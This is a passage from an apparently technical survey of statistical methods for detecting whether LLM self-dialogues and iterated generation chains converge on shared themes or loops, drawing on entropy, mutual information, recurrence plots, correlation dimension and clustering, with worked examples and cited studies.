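| All seeds lead to one theme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four seeds lead to one theme and four to another | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each run picks one of eight subjects by chance | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

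In all four cases, every run has frozen, so the entropy within each run is 0. Only pooling the runs shows whether they froze in the same place.

The last column combines the two before it. The mutual information between the seed $S$ and the ending $E$ is

$$I(S;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid S)$$

where $H(E \mid S)$ is the average entropy of the endings from a single seed. It measures how much the ending reveals about the seed. At 3 bits, someone who reads only the ending can name the seed. At 0 bits, they can only guess.

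The mutual information between seeds and endings is 0 both when all runs reach one theme and when endings are random. In both cases the ending doesn't depend on the seed, but only the first is convergence. A study should therefore also report the entropy of all endings. If that entropy is high, mutual information measures how much of the variety comes from the seeds.

Kong and colleagues produced varied endings without varied seeds. They trained Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning to give more diverse output. Separate runs from the same topic-free set-up then got stuck in different repetitive sequences, many of them nonsensical. This increased the distance between runs, and differences in the opening could not explain the increase.

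Mutual information of zero also does not prove that every trace of the seed has gone, because labels discard detail. If the seed was about baking, two speakers whose ending is labelled "mutual thanks" may still compare their friendship to rising dough. To look for such traces, an analyst could ask readers to guess the seed from the last turn and check whether they are right more often than the one in eight expected by chance.

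According to the data-processing inequality, if each turn depends only on the one before it, later turns cannot contain more information about the seed than earlier ones. This condition holds in the memoryless set-up of Maiti and colleagues. It fails when the models receive the whole transcript, because a speaker can then return to the seed topic at turn 40 after a long digression. Kong and colleagues cite the theorem only as an analogy, since their systems don't meet its assumptions. Even where the theorem applies, a run can keep all its information about the seed, for example by endlessly repeating a sentence about it.

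Small samples make estimates of mutual information too high, because they lower the estimated entropy of endings from one seed more than that of all endings. With one run per seed, the estimated entropy for each seed is always 0, so the mutual information estimate equals the estimated entropy of all endings whether or not the seed matters. For example, with eight seeds and four equally likely endings that don't depend on the seed, the true mutual information is 0, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.48 bits with five runs per seed and about 0.04 bits with 50.

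This bias has affected published results. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of the association between nouns' grammatical gender and the adjectives that modify them. With a better estimator, the mutual information fell from 20.0% to 11.4% of its maximum in Italian and from 20.5% to 10.5% in Spanish.

Corrections can fail badly when there are many categories relative to the number of samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) found that, in such cases, the Miller–Madow correction changed an average information estimate from 2.59 bits to −1.15 bits, although information cannot be negative. Several other corrections hardly changed the estimate, so their failure was harder to notice. A safer check is to shuffle the endings among the runs many times and recompute the mutual information each time. The real value is evidence that the seed matters only if it is clearly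 higher than the shuffled ones.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Entropy depends on the shares of the topics, whichever topics they are, so two windows about entirely different subjects can have the same entropy. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two distributions directly:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

It is 0 if the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 bit if they have no category in common.

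Suppose the early turns of a run are 80% about bread and 20% thanks, and the late turns are the reverse. Both windows have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so comparing entropies shows no change. Their average is an even mixture with an entropy of 1 bit, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats. Some studies report the square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.53 here when computed from bits. A study needs to state which of the three it uses.

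A high divergence between the early and late windows of one run shows that its topics changed. An analyst can compare the late windows of runs from different seeds to see whether they ended similarly. The divergence is 1 bit if one run ends in a loop about bread and the other in a loop about tides, and near 0 if both reach the same theme. Comparing the early windows of the same runs shows whether they were already alike at the start.

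Small samples also make this measure too high. Two windows of ten turns drawn from the same even mixture of four topics differ by 0.13 bits on average.

### Successive generations of a retrained model

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare repeats of an experiment in which models learn from machine-written text. In each generation, the current model writes 50,000 continuations of short prompts. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on this text, and that copy writes the text for the next generation. They run each condition five times.

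The divergence between repeats fell from 0.042 at generation 0 to 0.019 at generation 10. The paper calls this "cross-seed" divergence, but its seeds are the numbers that initialize a program's random choices, not different opening texts. The paper does not specify which distributions it compared or the base of the logarithm, but 0.042 is small whether the maximum is 1 bit or 0.69 nats. The repeats were already similar and became more so, which does not show that different starting points lead to the same ending.

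Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing that. The researchers started some repeats from ordinary text and others from artificial text with completely regular grammar, then scored how closely similarity in sentence structure followed similarity in meaning. The scores began at 0.41 for ordinary text and 0.52 for artificial text, and after ten generations they were 0.31 and 0.33. The narrower gap is better evidence of a common end state, although texts with the same score can be about different subjects.

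The researchers also measured the entropy of 50 types of sentence construction, which would be 5.64 bits if all were equally common. After ten generations the entropy was 3.14 bits, equivalent to about nine equally common constructions. When they kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests such as answering questions from the text, the entropy was 4.28 bits, equivalent to about 19. This measure could help detect when self-dialogues on different subjects develop similar sentence patterns.

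Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, while a self-dialogue only adds to the text the model reads. Each generation also consists of thousands of separate passages, none written in reply to another. Similar losses of variety in the two settings could therefore have different causes.

### Scoring one turn against another

Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale (2025), in *Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics*, used another kind of entropy to measure how closely speakers match each other's meaning. They tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash and reported 90 conversations for each. The prompts combined 30 topics with three tasks. For golf, for example, the speakers had to debate whether it is a sport, explain why it is one, or decide whether it is one.

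Their measure, convergence entropy, compares two utterances, which here are parts of a response. For each token in utterance $x$, it finds the token in utterance $y$ with the closest embedding and converts the distance into a probability $P_i$, which is higher for a closer match. The score is

$$H(x;y) = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

divided by the number of tokens. Lower values are meant to indicate closer alignment.

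The formula is modelled on conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing when another is known. But the probabilities of the different tokens do not have to add up to 1, so the score is not an amount of information in the usual sense. Each token's contribution also rises and then falls as its match gets worse. With natural logarithms, a token with $P = 0.9$ contributes 0.09, one with $P = 0.37$ contributes 0.37, and one with $P = 0.02$ contributes 0.08. A word with almost no counterpart can therefore look well aligned. This should be rare between long utterances, where most words have some near match, but it could be common when a turn shrinks to a single emoji.

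The average score was about 0.283 for both models. The models differed more in how the score varied with an utterance's position and with the distance between utterances. A simple classifier using these patterns identified the assigned task in 63% of Gemini's conversations and 48% of GPT-4o mini's, compared with 33% for guessing. It recognised 83% of Gemini's debates. The assigned task therefore affected how the speakers aligned, more strongly for Gemini.

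Each speaker gave only five responses, because Gemini tended to drift into irrelevant discussion in longer exchanges. That limit suits a study of tasks, but it may end conversations before the stage that matters for open-ended convergence.

All the scores also compare utterances from the same conversation. To test for a shared ending, an analyst could instead score the last turns of the bread and tides runs against each other, and then their first turns.

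Self-dialogues need a further comparison because both speakers are the same model and may write alike from the start. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) applied convergence entropy to a simulated online forum and used pairs of messages by the same speaker as a baseline. For a self-dialogue, turns from unrelated runs of the same model would be a better baseline. If turns within a conversation are no more alike than turns from unrelated runs, a low entropy score reflects the model's general style rather than the speakers adapting to each other.

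## Measuring how often a conversation returns to earlier turns

A distance curve compares each turn with a single reference point, such as the previous turn or the seed, so it can miss a conversation that returns to a subject after fifteen turns. A recurrence plot compares every turn with every other turn. Physicists introduced the method in 1987 to study systems that keep passing near the same state.

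### Building a plot

The analyst computes the distance between each pair of turns, chooses a threshold $\varepsilon$, and marks every pair closer than the threshold:

$$R_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(e_i, e_j) < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The marks go into a square grid with the turns in order along both sides. In this example, each turn is represented by a letter, and two turns match if they have the same letter. The run on the left ends by alternating between two messages, while the one on the right ends by repeating a single message.

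```
    a b c d c d c d          a b c d d d d d
a   ■ · · · · · · ·      a   ■ · · · · · · ·
b   · ■ · · · · · ·      b   · ■ · · · · · ·
c   · · ■ · ■ · ■ ·      c   · · ■ · · · · ·
d   · · · ■ · ■ · ■      d   · · · ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
c   · · ■ · ■ · ■ ·      d   · · · ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
d   · · · ■ · ■ · ■      d   · · · ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
c   · · ■ · ■ · ■ ·      d   · · · ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
d   · · · ■ · ■ · ■      d   · · · ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
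```

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is always full, because it compares each turn with itself. The halves on either side mirror each other, so one half, which contains 28 pairs for a run of eight turns, is enough for most purposes.

The recurrence rate is the share of pairs that have a mark:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} R_{ij}$$

A diagonal line of marks means that a stretch of turns came back in the same order. If turns 3 and 5 match, and turns 4 and 6 match too, then turns 5 and 6 retrace turns 3 and 4. Determinism is the share of marks that lie on such lines:

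$$\text{DET} = \frac{\sum_{l \ge 2} l\,P(l)}{\sum_{l \ge 1} l\,P(l)}$$

where $P(l)$ is the number of diagonal lines of length $l$. In the left-hand run, the three c's form three pairs and the three d's form another three. Four of these six marks make one diagonal line (turns 3 and 5, 4 and 6, 5 and 7, 6 and 8), and the other two make a second line. In the right-hand run, the five d's form ten pairs. Nine lie on lines of four, three and two marks, and the tenth, turns 4 and 8, stands alone.

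Laminarity is the share of recurrent points that lie on vertical lines. A vertical line means that one turn resembles several consecutive turns, so the conversation changed little over that stretch. Trapping time is the average length of the vertical lines. Both measures need the full grid, including the main diagonal, because using half the grid cuts vertical lines short.

| Measure | Meaning in a conversation | a b c d c d c d | a b c d d d d d |
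|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate | how often the run comes back to an earlier point | 6/28 = 0.21 | 10/28 = 0.36 |
| Determinism | how many of the returns retrace several turns in order | 6/6 = 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| Laminarity | how many of the marks come from staying in place | 0 | 25/28 = 0.89 |
| Trapping time | how many turns the run stays | no vertical lines | 5 |

Determinism hardly distinguishes the cycle from the standstill, but laminarity does.

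Despite its name, a high determinism score does not show that a process is deterministic. *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* (Marwan, 2010) gives the example of a process driven partly by random noise that scores 0.6. Some lines also arise by chance. If marks fell at random with a recurrence rate of $r$, a mark away from the edges would have a marked neighbour on its diagonal with probability $1-(1-r)^2$. That is 0.19 when 10% of pairs match and 0.75 when half of them do, so a determinism of 0.7 would be well above chance only in the first case.

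### Cycles that step distances miss

In the left-hand run, step distances stay high, so they don't reveal the cycle. Comparing each turn with the same speaker's previous turn does reveal it, but would not reveal a three-message cycle such as "a b c a b c", where turns one or two places apart always differ. On a recurrence plot, a cycle of any length produces parallel diagonal lines, and the gap between them is the cycle's length.

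Two-step cycles are common when a model keeps rewriting its own text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The main experiment used 1,000 English sentences from ten datasets, and four of the models also paraphrased 400 Chinese sentences. Later tests used 300 English paragraphs.

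To measure the period, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

$$\tau = 1 - \text{average of } d(T_i,\, T_{i-2})$$

Here $T_i$ is the text after round $i$, and the average runs from the third round to the last. The edit distance $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. On English sentences, $\tau$ was 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. In one example from GPT-4o mini, the filibuster was "a safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9 and "a protection" in round 8.

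A high $\tau$ does not by itself establish a cycle, because a text that has stopped changing scores 1. The analyst also needs the distance between consecutive versions. Wang and colleagues show this distance in grids that plot the distance between every pair of versions. These grids are recurrence plots without a threshold. They alternate between light and dark because even-numbered versions resemble each other more than they resemble odd-numbered ones.

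The cycle survived most attempts to break it. Raising GPT-4o mini's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 made the versions differ more, but they still alternated, and higher settings produced nonsense. The pattern also continued when four models took turns, or when the wording of the instruction changed at random between rounds. Some other changes weakened it:

| Change | $\tau$ without the change | $\tau$ with the change |
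|---|---|---|
| Instruction demands varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms replace 5% of the text after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions or deletions in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Even a value of 0.67 indicates a clear cycle, because it means the average distance between versions two rounds apart is 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

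The procedure made cycles more likely. In each round the model wrote ten candidates, and the most probable one went on to the next round. Picking a candidate at random weakened the periodicity, and ordinary self-dialogues sample a single reply. Wang and colleagues also found scores of 0.65 to 0.87 for other tasks. They attribute the cycles to the tasks being reversible, since the original text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. But two of the tasks alternated between opposite instructions, such as translating into Chinese and back, so a period of two was built into those tasks.

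The test with memory is closer to a self-dialogue. When the model also saw the previous version and had to write something different from both that and the current one, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Chat models usually see the whole transcript, so an analysis of self-dialogues should look for returns at every delay, not only at two turns.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues found in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that repeated rephrasing and round-trip translation sometimes settled into a small recurring set of sentences and sometimes kept producing new ones until the experiment ended.

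These results don't show that different texts converge with one another. The models had to preserve meaning, so a sentence about the filibuster ended up alternating between two sentences about the filibuster. A thousand texts could each end in a different loop, and all of them could have a high $\tau$.

### One plot from words and one from embeddings

An analyst can build two plots of the same run, one from the share of words that turns have in common and one from their embeddings. Suppose the bread run includes these turns:

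- Turn 4: "A good loaf takes time"
- Turn 9: "Monks brewed beer in the cellar"
- Turn 15: "A good loaf takes time"
- Turn 22: "Dough cannot be hurried"

The word plot matches only turns 4 and 15, while the embedding plot should also match turn 22 with both. Pairs marked in both plots indicate repetition, and pairs marked only in the embedding plot indicate a return to the subject in new words. The word plot can also mark pairs that the embedding plot doesn't, such as "What a wonderful thought about flour" and "What a wonderful thought about taxes", which share most of their words but not their subject.

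A repeated format can also produce patterns in an embedding plot. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applied recurrence plots to a model's internal representations of the text it was generating. Some plots showed stripes or grids, and the corresponding outputs were numbered suggestions or repeated templates. Two speakers who exchange revised plans could produce similar stripes even if each plan covers new ground, so some of the matching turns are worth reading.

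Researchers were using both kinds of plot on human talk before language models could hold a conversation. *Conceptual recurrence plots* (Angus, Smith and Wiles, 2012) compared turns by concept. According to a later review, *Recurrence Methods for Communication Data, Reflecting on 20 Years of Progress*, their software learned from a transcript which words tend to occur together, and scored each turn on about 100 concepts. It then shaded every pair of turns by similarity, without applying a threshold.

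Long turns contain more concepts, so they match other turns more often than short ones do. If the turns in a self-dialogue get shorter over time, this could hide a growing tendency to return to the same theme. Angus and colleagues drew each turn at a size proportional to its length, which shows the differences in length but doesn't correct for their effect on matching.

The review also reports that the computer scientists who first plotted conversations between people with dementia and their carers thought the level of recurrence was low. Speech pathologists and psychologists on the project considered it very high for speakers with such severe impairments. A self-dialogue's recurrence rate is likewise hard to interpret without the rate for comparable conversations.

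Heatmaps published online for two 40-turn self-dialogues show the cosine similarity of every pair of turns, without applying a threshold. One conversation is between two instances of Claude Opus 3 and the other between two instances of Claude Opus 4. In the Opus 3 conversation, the first 20 turns resemble each other, the last 20 resemble each other even more, and the two halves have little in common. The Opus 4 conversation divides the same way, but similarity within the second half is less uniform, and one or two turns near the middle resemble no others.

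A solid block indicates that the turns stayed similar to one another, whereas a cycle would produce stripes. The heatmap does not show whether the late turns share their wording or only a theme, or what that theme is. In a separate count of concept words for Opus 3, the theme was well-being and bliss, which dominated from about turn 10. That is roughly ten turns before the boundary between the blocks, so the two methods give different times for the change in the conversation. Each heatmap also shows only one conversation, so the difference between them could easily come from variation between runs, and another run of Opus 4 might have no break in the middle.

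### Choosing a threshold and excluding neighbours

A larger threshold produces more marks, and there is no general rule for choosing the value. Marwan lists several rules of thumb, such as keeping the threshold below 10% of the largest distance in the data, or setting it so that about 1% of pairs match. A run of 30 turns has 435 pairs, so the second rule would leave about four marks, too few to form many lines. *Chaos in reason* used 3%, and *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) used 10% for much longer texts by groups of models.

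Fixing the percentage gives every run the same recurrence rate. This makes it easier to compare the patterns in different plots, but a run that wanders and a run that has settled will appear to return equally often. To compare how often runs return, the analyst needs one distance threshold for all of them. One way to choose it is to pair turns from unrelated conversations and find the distance below which only 1% of the pairs fall. A run with a recurrence rate of 0.20 then has about 20 times as many matches as unrelated turns would. Kaplanski uses the rate of return as one of several criteria for classifying runs, which also requires a common scale. The analyst should repeat the calculation with a few other thresholds.

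Neighbouring turns often match because one answers the other, so marks close to the main diagonal reflect continuity more than a return to earlier turns. The usual remedy is to exclude a band of pairs around the diagonal, called a Theiler window. Jones and Hauert used a window of 3.

Excluding too many pairs also removes evidence. If the analyst leaves out all pairs one or two turns apart, the left-hand run in the example loses four of its six marks, though the line that matches turns 3 and 4 with turns 7 and 8 remains. The right-hand run loses seven of its ten marks. Runs need to be several times longer than the excluded band. If each point covers several turns, the band must also be wide enough to exclude overlapping windows, because the overlap itself creates lines. Marwan shows a diagonal line of 17 marks in pure noise when the noise is read in overlapping windows of six values.

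### Comparing with shuffled turns

A null comparison shows how much structure the same turns would have in random order. The analyst shuffles the turns many times, recomputes the statistics after each shuffle, and checks how often they match or exceed the values from the original order.

Shuffling the turns moves the marks around the grid but leaves the same pairs of turns matching, so the recurrence rate stays the same. Testing that rate requires turns from other conversations. Shuffling can test determinism, laminarity and trapping time, because they depend on where the marks lie.

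The eight-turn examples are short enough to count every possible order:

| Run | Possible orders | Orders with determinism at least as high | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d c d c d | 1,120 | 40 | 3.6% |
| a b c d d d d d | 336 | 24 | 7.1% |

The last five turns of the right-hand run are all the same message, yet the repetition is not significant at the usual 5% level in a shuffle test. Shuffle tests have little power on short runs, even when a reader can see at once that the conversation has stopped changing.

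A long run can pass the test too easily because neighbouring turns resemble each other in almost any conversation, even one that drifts steadily from subject to subject, and shuffling destroys that resemblance. Beating the shuffled copies therefore shows only that the order of the turns matters. Shuffling blocks of, say, five turns keeps most of the local continuity and gives a stricter test. If the speakers have different roles, the analyst should also shuffle each speaker's turns separately so that the roles still alternate. Marwan advises against using shuffled data for confidence intervals and suggests resampling the lines in the plot instead.

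Jones and Hauert used shuffling to look for structure over long delays. Groups of three models wrote for 100 rounds, with no task beyond an invitation to explore and play. The models had no memory between rounds except their messages and a shared store of text, which decayed and disappeared after about 16 rounds. Ten runs each produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words. Jones and Hauert cut each text into pieces of 1,000 characters, embedded them, and measured diagonal lines separately for each delay.

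The score multiplied determinism by the entropy of the line lengths, which is high when the lines have many different lengths. For delays of more than 15 rounds, all ten texts scored higher overall than 100 shuffled copies. Jones and Hauert conclude that the groups maintained themes for longer than any stored text survived.

Part of the excess may arise because they counted only delays with at least five lines, which favours delays at which the real text happens to be orderly. Applying the same selection to each shuffled copy would remove this bias. Repeated formats may also contribute, since some groups wrote the same kinds of entry every round. However, the run with the most regular naming scheme had one of the lowest scores, so format is unlikely to explain the whole result.

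The recurrence statistics measure how often a run returns to its own earlier turns, so they would be just as high even if no two runs had a subject in common. Each run developed its own invented names, such as "Aetheria" in one and "Ghost-Orchard" in another.

### Correlation dimension

Lowering the threshold always reduces the number of matches, and the speed of the reduction is another way to describe a text. If $S(\varepsilon)$ is the recurrence rate at threshold $\varepsilon$, the correlation dimension $d$ is the exponent in

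$$S(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^d$$

for small thresholds. If halving the threshold leaves a quarter of the matches, $d$ is 2. If it leaves about one in 90, $d$ is 6.5. A low value means that the text keeps passing very close to its earlier states.

*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) measures recurrence token by token. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The logarithms of these probabilities form a vector, and two positions recur if their vectors are close together. The correlation dimension calculated from these recurrences was about 6.5 for articles from a philosophy encyclopedia when the models were well trained. It averaged 1.83 for explicitly repetitive texts and was usually above 10 for texts with shuffled words.

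They also tested whether the measure detects what they call degeneration. GPT-4o wrote normal answers to 20 questions, as well as deliberately repetitive, incoherent and bland ones. Another model, Falcon3-10B, supplied the probabilities. Perplexity, shown for comparison, is a standard measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
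| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |

All three kinds of poor answer had a lower dimension than the normal ones, whereas perplexity was lower for two kinds and higher for the third. A drop in dimension can therefore be a sign that a self-dialogue is deteriorating, but it does not identify the cause, because repetitive and incoherent answers differ by only 0.16. Incoherent text can also have a high dimension, as shuffled words did.

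The dimension is less sensitive to surface form than counts of repeated words are. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii converted ten Japanese novels from the usual mixed script to a purely phonetic one, the dimension changed by 5.7% on average, while the share of repeated two-token sequences changed by 29.8%.

Correlation dimension requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which providers of closed models usually don't release. An analyst can instead get probabilities by running an open model on the transcript, as Du and Tanaka-Ishii did with GPT-4o's answers. The result is then based on the open model's predictions of the text, and may differ from one open model to another.

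A conversation has too few turns for this method to work on whole turns. Marwan cites a minimum series length, which is $10^{d/2}$ points for estimating a dimension of $d$ when the neighbourhood is one-tenth as wide as the data. A dimension of 6.5 needs about 1,800 points, which is feasible if each point is a token. Thirty embedded turns could not support an estimate above 3.

### Cross-recurrence between speakers and between runs

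A cross-recurrence plot, described in *Nonlinear analysis of bivariate data with cross recurrence plots* (Marwan and Kurths, 2002), compares two sequences. For a self-dialogue, one speaker's turns run along one side and the other speaker's along the other. If the second speaker always echoes what the first said two exchanges earlier, the marks form a line two places from the main diagonal. If both speakers keep to the same subject, the marks form a block. If each speaker repeats a different message, the cross plot is empty, although each speaker's own plot is full.

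Angus and colleagues turned such comparisons into 12 basic measures for human conversation. Each measure scores matches between a speaker's concepts and one set of turns: the speaker's own or the partner's, earlier or later, and at short, medium or long range. High scores for long-range matches with the speaker's own earlier turns and low scores for matches with the partner's would suggest that two instances are holding parallel monologues.

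The two sequences can also be whole runs from different seeds. If the bread run and the tides run each fall into a different loop, their own plots have solid blocks, but the cross plot stays empty. If both runs drift into mutual admiration, a block appears in the corner of the cross plot where their late turns meet. With embeddings, the block appears even if the runs have no sentences in common. Its edges show when each run began this pattern, for example at turn 12 for bread and turn 25 for tides.

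## Comparing where different conversations end

Two runs from different seeds may end alike because the model tends towards one theme, because the seeds had something in common, or by chance. For example, runs seeded with bread and beer could both arrive at yeast. Each additional seed on an unrelated subject that leads to the same ending makes the last two explanations less likely. If a model picked at random among ten equally common endings, two runs would match 10% of the time, but ten runs would all match only once in a billion. A study also needs several runs from each seed to separate the seed's influence from that of random sampling.

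### Distances between endings and between openings

The simplest test compares three average distances: between the openings of runs from different seeds, between the endings of those runs, and between the endings of runs from the same seed. In the following table, two texts are 0.2 apart if they share a theme and 0.8 apart otherwise.

| Where the runs go | Openings, different seeds | Endings, different seeds | Endings, same seed |
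|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps to the subject of its seed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All reach one theme | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Each reaches one of two themes by chance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each wanders off to a subject of its own | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Runs from different seeds have converged if their endings are closer together than their openings were. If endings from different seeds are also no further apart than endings from the same seed, the seed no longer makes a measurable difference.

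The model's first turn is a better choice of opening than the seed. People write most seeds, and a model's texts resemble one another in style, so the endings could be closer to one another than the seeds are even if every run stayed on its subject.

The number of pairs can make a result look more certain than it is. Ten seeds give 45 pairs, but each seed belongs to nine of them, so one unusual seed affects a fifth of the pairs. An analyst should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole seeds, not pairs.

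*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this comparison to a loop that alternates between images and written descriptions. The average distance between images from different starting points stayed practically constant over the generations, and so did the similarity of the descriptions' wording. If the loop had given every scene a futuristic style, the images would have become more alike. The images did move away from their originals, but measuring only that distance would not have shown that the changes had no common direction.

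### Predicting an ending from its opening

Researchers can also test whether the opening still matters by measuring how well it predicts the ending. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) did this with chains of model instances in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. The first instance received a text written by a person and one of three instructions: rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each later instance received the same instruction and the previous output. For each instruction and each of six models, they ran five 50-step chains from each of 20 texts. They scored every output for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

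For each property, they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

$$p_{\text{final}} = I + s\,p_{\text{initial}}$$

The slope $s$ shows how much of an initial difference remains. If each chain's output became the next chain's input and the same line still applied, the property would approach $I/(1-s)$, provided $s$ is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and $1-s$ its strength.

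Suppose a text's final positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1, is $0.3 + 0.4\,p_{\text{initial}}$. A text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.1. Further chains would move it to 0.34, then 0.44, and closer to the position of 0.5. The strength is 0.6.

Attraction was strongest when the models had to continue the text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B strengthened attraction in the two more constrained tasks, but not when the model continued the text. The main results held with a larger set of 100 texts and with differently worded instructions. An invitation to talk about anything constrains a model even less than an instruction to continue a text, so the study gives some reason to expect strong attraction in self-dialogues.

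A strength of 1, like a mutual information of 0, is ambiguous. It means the line's slope is 0, which happens whether all chains end at one value or each ends at a random one. An analyst therefore also needs to know how widely the endings scatter around the line. In the distributions Perez and colleagues show, toxicity collapsed into a narrow peak near 0, but positivity split into two peaks for both Llama 3 models. A straight line gives only one position, which may then fall between the peaks, where few texts end.

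They found a theoretical attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property, but this criterion is easy to meet because any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies. They got better support by estimating the attractors' positions from the first ten steps and comparing them with the outputs after 50 steps, though they judged the agreement by eye.

Even a strong attractor in one of these properties is weak evidence of convergence in theme, because a text about bread and a text about tides can both end up polite, cheerful and 200 words long.

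### Clustering the endings

An average distance of 0.5 between endings can conceal two themes, as in the third row of the table above, where no pair of endings is actually 0.5 apart. Clustering can separate them. The most common method, k-means, requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, $K$, and then works as follows:

1. Place $K$ centres among the endings.
2. Assign each ending to the nearest centre.
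3. Move each centre to the average of the endings assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

K-means always returns $K$ clusters, even if the data contain none. Given the numbers 1 to 8 and $K = 2$, it separates 1–4 from 5–8, although the gap between 4 and 5 is no larger than the others. Finding five clusters with $K = 5$ is therefore not evidence that the data contain five groups.

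One way to choose $K$ is to pick the number of clusters for which the clustering changes least when the data change slightly. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory behind this approach and describes the general procedure. For each $K$ from 2 upwards, the analyst draws many random subsamples, clusters each one, and measures how much the clusterings disagree about the items they share. The analyst then chooses the $K$ with the lowest average disagreement, which is called the instability.

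Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so comparing two clusterings requires matching their labels first. If one clustering labels five endings 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and another labels them 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, swapping the labels in the second gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. The two then disagree on one ending in five, a distance of 0.2.

Instability tends to increase with $K$ even in data without clusters, which biases the choice towards small $K$. Analysts often correct for this by dividing by the instability of artificial data without clusters, such as the same embeddings with each entry shuffled separately across the endings. Von Luxburg wrote that nobody had convincingly compared the many versions of the procedure, and that in her experience the correction often changed nothing.

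A stable clustering can also be wrong. If two of three real clusters lie close together, k-means with $K = 2$ will reliably merge them. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* looks for local peaks in stability, so it can report more than one level of grouping. For instance, self-dialogues might split stably into gratitude and planning, and each of those groups might split stably into several kinds.

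The procedure starts at $K = 2$ because a single cluster is perfectly stable by definition, so it cannot detect when every run reaches the same theme. In that case, the analyst has to rely on the distances between seeds. Subsampling individual runs also makes the clusters look stable, because runs from the same seed resemble each other and some from every seed remain in the subsample. Leaving out whole seeds is a harder test.

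Once the clusters are stable, the analyst should check which seeds the runs in each cluster came from. A cluster containing only runs seeded with bread probably reflects the seed. A cluster with runs from most seeds is evidence of a common ending, and the next question is its basin share, the fraction of runs that end there.

### Five clusters in DeepSeek V3's answers

Ko and Geiping cite an informal experiment, published online, that looked for attractors by clustering. The experimenter gave DeepSeek V3 each of the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection of chats and asked it to describe which part of itself felt "most alive right now". The experimenter then embedded the answers, used UMAP to reduce each embedding to 50 numbers, and tried four ways of choosing the number of clusters, all of which gave five.

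The agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four used the same UMAP-reduced data. Like t-SNE, UMAP mainly preserves close neighbours, and it can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Repeating the analysis on the full embeddings would show whether the five clusters depend on the reduction.

The experimenter treated the clusters as tentative attractors and a starting point. About 20% of the conversations were close to pornographic, which accounts for a cluster of "sensual" answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no such cluster. The experimenter acknowledged that the answers may not correspond to distinct internal states, and suggested using more varied conversations, generated by the model itself. A reader pointed out that the unusual question could have created the clusters, and proposed testing whether they still appear with a plainer question.

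In a further test, a simple classifier predicted each answer's cluster from the conversation before it. Its average kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.505. This is evidence against a shared ending, because the answers still depended heavily on the preceding conversation. The experimenter hoped such predictions could help screen dangerous prompts.

### The debates of Ko and Geiping

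Ko and Geiping made the most detailed comparison of endings so far, using debates between models. They list ten models from six developers, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron 3 Nano, and their main comparison covers eight of them. The 20 debate topics range from the death penalty and corporate taxes to school uniforms and Pokémon Go.

Debates lasted 20 turns and began with a neutral statement of the topic. One speaker's instructions included arguments for a proposal, and the other's included arguments against it. Both sets of instructions also described the setting as "a vibrant online discussion forum" and asked for thoughtful opinions. In some debates both speakers were the same model, which Ko and Geiping call self-play, and in others they were different models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated only itself, for ten turns instead of 20 because of the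 cost.

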